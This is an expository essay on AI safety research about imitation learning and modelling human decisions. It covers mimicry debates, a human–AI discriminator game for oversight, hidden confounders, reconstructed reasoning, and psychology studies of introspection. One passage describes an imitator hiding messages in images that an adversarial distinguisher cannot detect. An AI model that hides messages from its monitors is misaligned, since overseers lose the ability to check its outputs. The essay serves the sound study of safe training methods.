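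A simpler calculation shows where the extra probability comes from. In the earlier example, the clerk approves a borderline claim 80% of the time, while the learner approves it 75% of the time, refuses it 15% of the time, and asks her 10% of the time. Including her decisions when asked, the claim is approved 83% of the time and refused 17% of the time. In general, if the learner asks with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it was for the person. If the values of θ over a whole run never total more than 5, no event becomes more than e⁵, or about 150, times as likely. A learner that soon rarely needs to ask is therefore much safer than the general bound suggests. In the travel agency, even this calculation gives no useful limit, because about 487 requests allow an enormous multiplier, although nothing went wrong in the simulations.

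Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no computational model will match a real person exactly, so the assumption that one of the hypotheses does will often fail. They hope an approximate match would be enough, but haven't proved it. Choosing α is also difficult, because it requires an estimate of w. If the shortest program for a person's policy takes 1,000 bits, w might be about 2^−1,000, and with α smaller still, the learner would have to consider a vast number of hypotheses. Watching the person for a while before acting quickly raises the weight of the true policy if most other hypotheses predict different actions early on. It does little to rule out hypotheses that differ from the true policy only in some later situation, such as one in which the clerk changes her rules at the first power cut.

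### When the machine can't do what the person does

If a machine is physically unable to do what a person does, no amount of data will make its policy match hers. In Christiano's block-stacking example, the person succeeds quickly 95% of the time and otherwise fails, while the robot can only stack the blocks slowly or fail. The KL divergence from using her behaviour to predict the robot's is lowest if the robot always fails. *Against mimicry* claims that always failing also maximises the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, and makes them hardest to tell apart.

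The claim about telling the person and the robot apart depends on the measure. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Failure is the only outcome that both the person and the robot produce. If the robot fails with probability f, their distance is 1 minus the smaller of f and the person's failure rate of 0.05, which is 0.95 for every robot that fails at least 5% of the time. A judge who sees one attempt, equally likely to come from either, can then identify its source at most 97.5% of the time. The table also includes a judge who states a probability that the attempt came from the robot and is scored by negative log-likelihood. A higher score means the judge finds the two harder to tell apart.

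| Robot | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation distance | Best accuracy of a guessing judge | Best score of a judge who states a probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | 0.95 | 97.5% | 0.10 |
| Fails half the time, otherwise slow | Infinite | 0.95 | 97.5% | 0.08 |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise slow | Infinite | 0.95 | 97.5% | 0.03 |
| Never fails, always slow | Infinite | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |

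The useless robot that always fails is as hard to spot as the useful one that fails 5% of the time if the judge only guesses, but harder to spot if the judge states a probability. Constant failure also maximises the chance that two separate attempts have the same outcome, which is 0.05 × f, where f is the robot's failure rate. So Christiano is right about most of his measures. Total variation distance doesn't solve the problem either, because it rates the two robots equally. The designer would have to choose between them using some other preference, such as a preference for stacked blocks.

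Cohen replies to Christiano that an imitator should predict the person well, so its training would minimise the KL divergence in the other direction, which measures the loss from using the model to predict her. He accepts that an imitator with too little data or a poor approximation to ideal prediction might fail as the block-stacking robot does, but says a good one would learn everything she can do that it is able to learn. In his view, those who complain that the robot should just get the blocks stacked want something more capable than an imitator, and such a system would be better if anyone could make it safe.

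This reply works best when the obstacle is a lack of learning. A language model can output any text it can predict, so better prediction makes it a better copy, although people disagree about how much exact imitation would require. The robot's obstacle is physical, and reversing the divergence doesn't help. The reversed divergence is infinite for every robot, because the person usually does something no robot can do. Even if the robot could stack the blocks quickly once in a million attempts, it would score best by failing in nearly all the others, because the person sometimes fails but never stacks the blocks slowly.

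### Meeting halfway

Christiano's alternative is to change what the person demonstrates. If she takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, the robot can copy her. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, presents this as a game with three players. Hugh is a human, Arthur is the AI in training, and Eva is another AI that tries to tell which of the two produced a given piece of work. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, though Hugh must always complete the task.

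In the block example, Eva would soon learn that only Hugh stacks quickly. Hugh would slow down, Arthur would match him, and Eva could no longer tell them apart by speed. The method works if both can do the task in a way that Eva can't attribute to one of them. Their shared abilities may be much narrower than either one's alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but they have no shared way of moving.

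The safety argument is that the two AIs, Arthur and Eva, care only about the guessing game, so neither gains anything from its effects on the world. Hugh makes all the decisions about how to do the task. Hugh would be very unlikely to commit a catastrophic act, so if Eva can recognise one, it is strong evidence that Arthur was responsible. Arthur therefore has a reason to avoid such acts.

This requires Hugh to understand how Eva tells his actions from Arthur's. He could learn this by trial and error from detailed feedback, by inspecting Eva's model if it is transparent, or from Eva's explanations of its judgements. Eva and Arthur also need to be roughly equal in ability, as was necessary in experiments with similar training methods. Playing the game for every decision would take too much of Hugh's time, so the proposal is to let Arthur act alone in most cases and pause occasionally before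 an action takes effect. Hugh then works out his own action, and Eva compares the two.

A copy trained this way would be less useful as a baseline agent, because it would resemble Hugh trying to look like Arthur, and its probabilities would no longer describe what Hugh does when left to himself. It might still be a good target for a robot that has to act.

The game extends a method that Abbeel and Ng described in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They suppose that a driver wants some weighted combination of measurable features, such as avoiding collisions and staying in the middle lane, but can't say what the weights are. Their algorithm finds a policy that does about as well as the driver by her own standards.

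1. Start with any policy and estimate how much of each feature it accumulates, with later steps counting for less.
2. Find the weights under which the driver beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some random mixture of the policies accumulates nearly the same features as the driver. The mixture must then do nearly as well as she does under any weights of limited size, including her true ones, even if the algorithm never finds them. Matching features is much weaker than matching behaviour. If the only feature is whether the clerk pays, a policy that pays 80% of claims at random matches a clerk who pays exactly the 80% that come with receipts.

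In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano identifies Hugh with the driver, Eva with step 2 and Arthur with step 4. The main difference between his version and Abbeel and Ng's is that they assume reinforcement learning can do as well as the person under any weights. Christiano describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the AI can't learn to. The weights may then come to reward collecting stars, and the AI will waste its effort trying to collect them and score few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. In Christiano's version, the human player notices that collecting stars distinguishes him from the AI and stops.

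### Adversarial and retrodictive training

Jessica Taylor's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, on Arbital, compares two general ways to train a system to imitate a human answering questions with text or pictures. In adversarial training, the imitator gets a score for fooling a distinguisher that tries to tell its answers from a human's. In what Taylor calls retrodiction, the imitator gives a probability distribution over answers, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. Behavioural cloning with negative log-likelihood is a form of retrodiction.

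Adversarial training makes some failures easy to see. If people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the distinguisher only has to check the solution. Under retrodiction, the imitator would get a poor score, but an engineer could not tell from the score alone whether the imitator was incompetent or the human's answers were hard to predict. Estimating the noise ceiling would settle this but requires many answers to the same question.

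Retrodiction also has a computational problem, because a system that produces human-like answers may be unable to calculate how likely it was to produce a particular answer. Taylor notes that some things a machine can imitate efficiently may have no efficient probabilistic model. Language models avoid part of this problem, since they compute the probability of any text one token at a time, but they may still be unable to learn to give the right answer a high probability.

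In adversarial training, the imitator may differ from people in ways the distinguisher can't detect. Taylor's example is an imitator that produces photos of cat drawings, as people do, but hides messages in them. If the distinguisher can't find the messages, training does nothing to remove them. Taylor lists avoiding this problem as an advantage of retrodiction, because a model that assigns probability to pictures with hidden messages has less left for the pictures people really make. But the penalty is tiny if the messages are rare, for the same reason that rare disasters barely affect a model's negative log-likelihood.

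## Decisions that depend on things the learner never sees

All of these training methods use records of what a person did in a situation, and the records may omit part of what led her to do it. She may have had information the learner lacks, as when a clerk recognises a customer's face but the record lists only the price and the receipt. She may also have thought for an hour before deciding, while the record shows only the decision. If information is missing, a model trained to imitate her can fail even when it predicts her decisions as well as the records allow. Omitting her reasoning often does no harm in familiar situations, but it leaves the model's behaviour in new ones uncertain.

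### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem of missing information with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Suppose a model learns from records of which box she opened and what she found, but not of what she knew. It learns that she opens each box half the time, and that the box she opens always contains the prize.

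Both predictions about her are correct. But if the model acts in her place, it opens a box at random, using its predicted probabilities, and then uses the same records to predict what is inside. Whichever box it opens, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the true chance is one half.

The mistake is in one step of the calculation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is in box 1, given that the expert opens box 1, is

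(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that she opens box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't. They belong in the calculation only if whoever chose the box knew where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues describe fixing this by treating the model's own actions as interventions, meaning choices made without the hidden knowledge that normally guides them. The 1 and the 0 then drop out, and the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at one half. What the model finds in the box still counts as evidence, so a frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2.

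The mistake of treating one's own choices as evidence does more damage when there are many decisions. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. If a copy makes the mistake, playing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best one, compared with any other, by six. A loss only divides those odds by three, so playing a machine and losing still doubles them. This copy settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs of twenty plays. A copy that treated its choices as interventions tried more machines, and by the end of each of its three runs it was mostly playing the best one.

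Applying the cure requires knowing what causes what. If someone had waited for the expert to choose and then put the prize in the box she had chosen, the records of the two boxes would look the same, but opening a box really would guarantee a prize. A learner can't distinguish these two cases from the records alone, however many it has.

An expert who can see the hidden fact can help during training. The model acts, the expert says what she would have done, and the model's score depends on the probability it gave to her answer. DAgger is similar, but it corrects for unfamiliar situations and helps less if the clone already predicts the expert perfectly, whereas the bias from hidden information remains however good the clone is. Without the expert, training becomes difficult once the model chooses an action that differs from the recorded one, because the recording doesn't show what would have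 happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a case where the prize was in the other box. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem.

Language models face the same risk whenever they continue a text that they partly wrote. An employee who tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu has normally seen the menu, so in human text the statement is good evidence about the menu. A chatbot may write the same sentence as a guess and then treat it as equally good evidence. The problem largely disappears when the context contains the hidden information, such as the menu itself, because the chatbot's statement then adds no further evidence.

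### When a copy can still do as well

Even a copy that draws no false conclusions finds the frog half the time. The expert never finds it, even though she opens both boxes equally often, so the copy can cause an outcome she never would while taking only actions she would take. Hidden information also violates the fairness condition in the guarantee for learners that never restart, because the result of opening a box depends on who chose it.

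Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when an imitator can match a person's results despite hidden causes. Their example uses drone recordings of highway traffic, which show the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also watches. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the driver always gets the best score, 1. A clone that exactly reproduces her probability of each action, given everything the drone records, scores 0.5 on average.

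They prove that copying a person's action probabilities, given the observations the imitator uses, reproduces her results if, once those observations are fixed, no hidden cause links her action to the outcome except through the action's own effect. If this condition fails, no method works for every world with the same pattern of causes, though the observed frequencies sometimes make imitation possible in a particular case. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a corresponding condition for tasks with several decisions.

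To see why some hidden causes are harmless, let s be the recorded situation, h the hidden cause, a the action and y the outcome. The probability of an outcome when the person acts is

P(y) = Σ P(s) P(h|s) P(a|s,h) P(y|s,a,h),

where the sum covers every s, h and a. If the outcome doesn't depend on h, the last factor becomes P(y|s,a), and adding up the two middle factors over h gives P(a|s). A clone can learn P(a|s) from the records, so it gets the same outcomes as the person.

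If the clerk who pays 80% of borderline claims refuses the rest because she is tired, and her tiredness is unrelated to which claims are honest, a clone that refuses 20% at random does as well as she does. But if fraudsters bring 20% of these claims, and she recognises their faces and refuses their claims, the clone still refuses 20% at random. It therefore pays 80% of the fraudulent claims and refuses 20% of the honest ones.

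In both cases the clone's negative log-likelihood is 0.500 nats, the best possible score without the missing information, so the score can't show whether a hidden cause is harmful. A quantilizer built on this clone is guaranteed only to keep its losses within a multiple of the clone's, whereas the clerk lost nothing to these fraudsters. To rule out such problems using the condition, someone would have to list what affects both her decisions and their results. That might be possible for a refund desk, but not for most of a person's life.

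### Seeing everything without knowing what mattered

A model that imitates a person can also go wrong when its training data contain everything she saw. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines causal confusion as the case where the learner receives all of the person's inputs but no indication of which ones caused her actions. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works only while the two are together.

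de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings well, since during most of a long stop the light is on and the driver is braking. On the road, however, the light won't come on until the clone brakes.

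To test for this, they trained pairs of clones on the same demonstrations, which came from programs rather than people. One clone in each pair could also see the demonstrator's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. The tasks were two control problems, Mountain Car and Hopper, and three Atari games. All the clones predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the clones without the extra information approached the demonstrator's performance, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action predicted the demonstrator better than its partner did, but played worse.

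de Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier experiment on simulated driving. A clone that saw the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989), but it covered about half the distance and had 6.49 collisions on average against 3.38. The number of collisions varied widely in both cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes one widespread form of the problem, in which the clone simply repeats the previous action.

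De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act on any chosen subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset works. One way is to run the network in the task with different subsets and compare the total reward. Another is to ask the demonstrator about situations where the subsets lead to different actions. Comparing rewards identified the true causes in Mountain Car and Hopper after tens of trial runs. Asking the demonstrator helped in those two tasks but not in the Atari games, which is a drawback for anyone modelling a person, because they may have no reward to measure. A more recent method, *GABRIL* (2025), uses records of where people looked to guide the learner towards what mattered to them, but gaze can't reveal the influence of something a person remembered.

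### Thinking that left no record

A columnist's newspaper regularly asks her whether the council should close some street to cars. She writes several drafts, throws them away and sends in a finished essay. Let x be the request, a the essay, and z the thinking and drafting in between. The probability of an essay is then a sum over everything she might have thought:

P(a|x) = Σ P(z|x) P(a|x,z).

A learner that sees only requests and essays can estimate the left-hand side as precisely as its data allow. It can't work out the two factors on the right, because many combinations of them give the same total. Suppose half of the columnist's first drafts are about safety, and 90% of those become essays in favour of closing the street. The other half are about the local shops, and 30% of those become essays in favour. Altogether, 60% of her essays favour closure (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). A columnist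 who writes no drafts and favours closure 60% of the time would leave the same record of positions.

Two extreme accounts fit any set of records. In one, the columnist's thoughts make no difference to what she writes, and in the other, she composes the whole essay in her head and then copies it out. Changing the conditions might rule one out. If the editor tells her to write only about the shops, the columnist who drafts will favour closure 30% of the time, and the one who doesn't will presumably stay at 60%.

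The full text of an essay reveals more about the writer's thinking than its conclusion alone. Suppose she opens with a road accident in 80% of the essays that began as safety drafts and in 10% of the others. After such an opening, the probability that she began with a safety draft is 8/9, and the probability that the essay will favour closure rises from 60% to 83%. A language model that predicts the rest of her essay well must use this connection to some extent. It can learn about her thinking to the extent that her thinking affected the text, but it cannot learn about a discarded draft that changed nothing in the final version.

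When the model writes an essay, it picks an opening and then continues as though it were working from a matching draft. The same step misled the copy with the two boxes, but here it does no harm. If the model draws each part of the essay from the right probabilities given the earlier parts, it produces whole essays with the same frequencies as the columnist's. Problems arise when the hidden cause also affects something outside the text. If the columnist writes that most shopkeepers on the street are losing money, she has probably asked them. The model can write the same sentence without that evidence, and the rest of its essay will still rely on the claim just as hers would.

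A clone that gets the rate of single decisions right may still get a series of them wrong if the same hidden thought affects several decisions. Suppose the clerk decides each Monday whether to be strict that week, and is strict in half of all weeks. She pays 60% of borderline claims in strict weeks and all of them in lenient weeks, which makes 80% overall. In a week with ten borderline claims, she pays all ten about 50% of the time. A clone that pays each claim with probability 80%, regardless of earlier decisions, does so only 11% of the time. A clone that is given the week's earlier decisions avoids most of this error, because a single refusal shows that the week is a strict one.

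### Reconstructing the missing thoughts

A model that predicts a finished essay directly has to produce in a short calculation what took the writer an afternoon. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to write out plausible versions of the missing thoughts and use them. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to fill in the background knowledge and reasoning behind each passage of a set of mathematical web pages. They then trained a much smaller model on the pages and these thoughts together.

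The small model solved 25.4% of the problems in a standard mathematics test after training on pages with the thoughts included, and 5.7% after training on the same pages without them. When GPT-4o-mini instead rewrote the pages to include reasoning in the text, the small model solved 19.4%. Much of the gain therefore came from adding a stronger model's reasoning, whatever its form.

Ruan and colleagues also let the small model improve its own reconstructions, after starting it off with some of GPT-4o-mini's. For each passage it proposes four thoughts and picks one at random, with chances proportional to

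P(z|x) P(a|x,z) / q(z|x,a),

where x is now the preceding text, a is the passage, and q is the probability of proposing the thought after reading the passage. The model then trains on the thoughts it picked and starts again. The formula favours thoughts that are likely beforehand and that make the passage likely. A thought that simply contains the whole passage predicts it perfectly but is very unlikely beforehand, so it gains no advantage. Performance improved for at least three rounds. The measures were test scores and how well the model predicted new pages, and neither shows whether the authors of the pages had thoughts like these.

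Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, applied the sum over unseen thoughts to conversation. Their model reads a dialogue, writes a thought and then predicts the next human reply. Because the sum itself is unstable to train on, they maximised a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm:

log Σ P(z|x) P(a|x,z) ≥ Σ P(z|x) log P(a|x,z).

The average negative log-likelihood of real replies was 3.56 before training, 1.72 after ordinary training on the replies, and 1.24 after training with thoughts. When people compared the model's replies with the real ones, they preferred the model's 36.5% of the time before training, 47.25% after ordinary training, and 49.75% after training with thoughts. With 100 samples and two judges, the last two figures are too close to tell apart. Gandhi and colleagues also tried rewarding the model when another language model rated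 its reply as similar to the real one. The ratings rose throughout training, but the negative log-likelihood got worse, reaching 10.2 when the model wrote thoughts first.

Better prediction of this kind doesn't make the thoughts more human. The right-hand side of the inequality scores each thought separately, and the model writes the thought before it sees the reply. When the columnist takes a position on closing a street, her draft leads to either a 90% or a 30% chance of favouring closure. Her process would have an average loss of 0.925 nats under this measure, while a model whose every thought left the chance at 60% would have a loss of only 0.673 nats. Training therefore favours thoughts that help to calculate the probabilities over thoughts that, like hers, commit to one line of argument.

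Thoughts that a model writes after seeing the finished work have a different weakness. They may be tidier than the real ones. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) asks for a thought process that makes a piece of writing feel like its "inevitable product". Similarly, *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) gives a model finished code and tells it to rewrite weak steps of the reasoning as if solving the problem for the first time. A columnist's lost drafts would contain arguments she abandoned and perhaps a conclusion she reversed, but a reconstruction is unlikely to include them.

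*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate real reasons from rationalisations, which are made up afterwards to fit the action. If someone in a café orders orange juice, "I was feeling thirsty" fits but would explain ordering water at least as well, while "I like orange juice" explains why they chose orange juice in particular.

1. A language model sees a conversation and a person's actual reply, and writes four possible trains of thought that could have led to it, without quoting the reply.
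2. A model that can't see the reply tries to reconstruct it from the conversation and each train of thought.
3. The method keeps the train of thought that gives the closest reconstruction.

They tested this on eight people, including two US Supreme Court justices and two British prime ministers. A model predicted each person's replies in new conversations from past examples with reconstructed thoughts attached. Another language model judged which of two predictions was closer to the real reply. Thoughts chosen by reconstruction beat thoughts written in a single attempt in 54.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and in 52.1% with a different judge. Training a small model to write thoughts that allow good reconstructions raised the figure to 70%, though only for the prime ministers and only for the smallest of the four models they trained.

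Zhu and colleagues also ran a test with GPT-5-mini in place of the person, so that they knew the true reasoning. Examples that included the model's own reasoning led to better predictions of its replies than examples with another model's reconstructions in 56.4% of 307 comparisons. True reasoning therefore helps prediction. Reasoning can also help without being true, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim that their method recovers what people really thought. The nearest equivalent test with a person would be to ask her what she was thinking.

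## What people can report about how they decide

The simplest way to fill this gap would be to ask the person. The clerk could write a sentence beside each decision, such as "no receipt, and I didn't know him", and an engineer could train a model on both. This helps only if her sentences describe what led to her decisions, and psychologists have argued for nearly fifty years about how often such reports are accurate.

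### Reasons that come from general theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case against trusting people's reports about how they decide. In their best-known study, an interviewer showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

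In another study, students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example that came to mind in categories such as detergents. Memorising "ocean-moon" made them more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

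Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a decision by judging which causes are plausible, using general theories about why people do things, rather than by remembering how they made it. The clerk who is more generous in the morning would probably mention the receipt or the customer's manner, because the time of day isn't a plausible reason for a refund.

If this is right, an outsider with the same general theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Wilson describe a test by Nisbett and Bellows in which participants read the file of a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They measured the real effect of each fact by comparing groups who had read different files. Participants reported how much each fact had influenced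 them, and a separate group of observers, who had not seen the file, guessed how much each would.

| Judgement about the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

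Participants were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to matter, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

This criterion also works well for judging what a report could add to a trained model. A language model was trained on a vast number of explanations of why people do things, so it is in much the same position as an observer. If the clerk's sentence only repeats what anyone would have guessed, it gives the model no information specific to her.

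This case has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also allow that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The correlations for the job applicant use group averages. If the coffee influenced one participant and the credentials another, and each knew it, the averages would hide their self-knowledge.

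*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects to the usual lesson of the stocking study, arguing that sceptical readings fail to identify what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper might, for instance, know that she compared the pairs by touch but not know that their order had biased the comparison. Her report would be accurate about the steps she was aware of but would leave out something that affected the result.

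### Reasons for choices people didn't make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect false explanations in individual people. The researchers showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

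In 46 of 354 trials, or 13%, participants noticed immediately that the faces had been swapped. Including everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed raised the figure to at most 26%. Even with unlimited time and two quite different faces, participants immediately noticed no more than 27% of the swaps. This effect, which Johansson and colleagues call choice blindness, also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched samples of jam and tea after people had chosen between them, and participants detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

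People explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some of their reasons fit only the face they had rejected, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Other reasons fit only the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph now shown, so some trace of the real decision had evidently survived.

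These results make it hard to screen explanations for use as training data. An engineer couldn't keep only the confident, detailed ones, because people explained real choices with no more confidence or detail than choices they hadn't made. The results don't prove that people also invent their reasons when nobody has swapped the photographs, and Johansson and colleagues treat that as the radical interpretation.

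### Thinking aloud

All of these studies asked people to explain a choice after making it. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished explaining a decision from thinking aloud, in which a person says whatever is passing through her mind while she works on a task. On their account, thinking aloud reports information she is already attending to. It may slow her down, but it shouldn't much change the steps she takes. Explaining also requires her to work out why she did something, and she may fill the gaps with her general theories.

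The difference could be large for the columnist who throws away her drafts. A recording of her thinking aloud as she writes might include the arguments she abandons. If an editor asks her the next day how she reached her conclusion, she may well leave those arguments out.

Nisbett and Wilson accept that their evidence doesn't rule out accurate reports under better conditions, such as when researchers coach people in what to notice and then interrupt them mid-decision. But thinking aloud can't capture what a person never notices. A shopper could describe every thought she had about the stockings without revealing that their position affected her choice, and a clerk who recognises a fraudster's face may have nothing to report except that she recognised it.

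### Which decisions people report well

The psychologist Adam Morris and colleagues have measured self-knowledge in individuals instead of groups. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), participants saw many pairs of rental homes, compared in a table on nine attributes, and chose one home from each pair. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers separately worked out the weights that best explained each person's choices and compared them with the weights that person had reported.

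The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 among 237 people choosing homes, 0.86 among 251 people in a second version of that study, and 0.57 among 235 people choosing films. In the two studies of homes, about half of the participants had based their choices on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding such people lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Of 147 decision scientists who predicted the result for homes, only three expected a correlation as high as 0.80, and their average prediction was 0.44.

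People were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. The researchers allowed for six methods, built from three common shortcuts: using only one attribute, weighting all relevant attributes equally, and counting the attributes on which each home is better, ignoring by how much. Between 35% and 47% of participants identified the method that best fitted their choices, compared with 17% expected by chance.

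A model given the accurate weights a person places on each attribute can still predict the wrong choice if it has the wrong method for how she decides. Suppose she gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20. One flat scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. If she multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, the first flat wins by 0.715 to 0.555. If she treats both attributes as equally important, the second wins by 1.4 to 1.1.

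Morris and colleagues also applied a demanding version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices, guessed the weights and method behind them, and earned a bonus for accuracy, but the participants still did better. The observers' average correlation with the fitted weights was 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films, or about 0.63 and 0.32. The participants may have been observing their own decisions, or they may have known other things about themselves, such as a long-standing dislike of small flats. Either kind of knowledge would help someone model a particular person, because an observer with the same general theories lacks it.

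These reports add a limited amount, though, because the researchers calculated the correct weights from the choices alone. A model with enough of a person's choices could therefore learn the weights without asking her. Reports would be most useful when a person has made few choices of the relevant kind, as with a once-in-a-lifetime decision, but nobody has shown that they are as accurate for such decisions.

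The conditions also made it easier for participants to know how they decided. The researchers told participants choosing homes to pay attention to how they made their choices, and the tables listed every attribute that could matter. People rarely make real decisions under such conditions. Morris and colleagues add that people may be less accurate, or less honest, about choices that involve other people and their own prejudices.

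People were less aware of the kind of influence that Nisbett and Wilson studied, but still partly aware of it. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making*, gave 727 people tasks designed to produce eleven well-known biases, then asked whether and how each had affected them. Reported and real influence correlated at 0.3 to 0.45, and many participants were almost perfectly accurate. People seem to report best on the features they deliberately compared, and less well on how they combined those features or on influences they had no reason to suspect.

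### Records that need no introspection

Researchers can also learn about a decision from what a person does while making it, most simply from how long she takes. In evidence accumulation models, a person gathers noisy evidence until the total favours one option strongly enough for her to choose it. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* describes how this applies to choices between things people value. At each moment, the person has only a noisy sense of what each item is worth to her, and the evidence builds up at a rate that depends on the difference between those values.

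Sullivan and Huettel (2021) say a key advantage of these models is that they can separate a bias towards one option from a willingness to decide on less evidence. For example, three clerks might each refund the same borderline claim 80% of the time. Each clerk keeps a running total that rises with evidence for a refund and falls with evidence against it. She pays when the total reaches an upper limit and refuses when it reaches a lower limit equally far from zero. Random noise adds a variance of 1 per second to the total, and decision times exclude reading the claim and pressing a button.

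| Clerk | Average evidence for a refund per second | Limits | Starting total | Average time to refund | Average time to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.69 | ±1 | 0 | 0.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Cautious | 0.35 | ±2 | 0 | 3.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Biased | 0 | ±1 | 0.6 | 0.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

A model trained only on the three clerks' decisions would learn the same 80% refund rate for each, but their decision times differ. The cautious clerk takes four times as long as the quick one, and the biased clerk takes longer to refuse than to refund because her total starts close to the upper limit. The difference would matter if a claim showed strong signs of fraud. The cautious and quick clerks would usually refuse it, but the biased clerk, if she always ignored the evidence, would still pay 80% of the time.

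These conclusions depend on the accumulation model being roughly right. A slow refusal might also mean that the clerk was rereading the policy or that a colleague had interrupted her.

Eye movements show which parts of a claim she looked at in that time, in what order and for how long. Sullivan and Huettel note that accumulation models predict better when they include data on gaze, pupil size or brain activity. But a person can look at a price without using it, and can take in something at the edge of her vision without looking directly at it.

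The Mouselab method makes it easier to follow how people search for information. A computer shows a table with covered cells, and the person must open each cell with the mouse to see what is in it. If she is choosing between two flats and opens only their rents before deciding, she can't have used the table to compare their kitchens. If she opens everything about one flat and then everything about the other, she may be adding up the merits of each. If she opens both rents and then both sizes, she is more likely to be comparing the flats one attribute at a time.

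Mouselab is better at ruling out decision processes than at identifying the one a person used. A person who opens every cell may ignore half of them, and the record doesn't show how she combined the rest. Having to click also means information takes more effort to get, so people may consider less of it than they would with an ordinary table.

### What these records add to a trained model

A learner that sees only situations and decisions can learn only the combined effect of all the thoughts that might connect them. With a record of the thoughts, it could learn separately which thoughts a situation prompts and which decisions those thoughts lead to. In an early demonstration, *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) trained an agent in a simulated world of rooms and objects to imitate thoughts written in words as well as actions. The agent learned faster than a behavioural clone trained only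 on the actions, and its advantage grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks.

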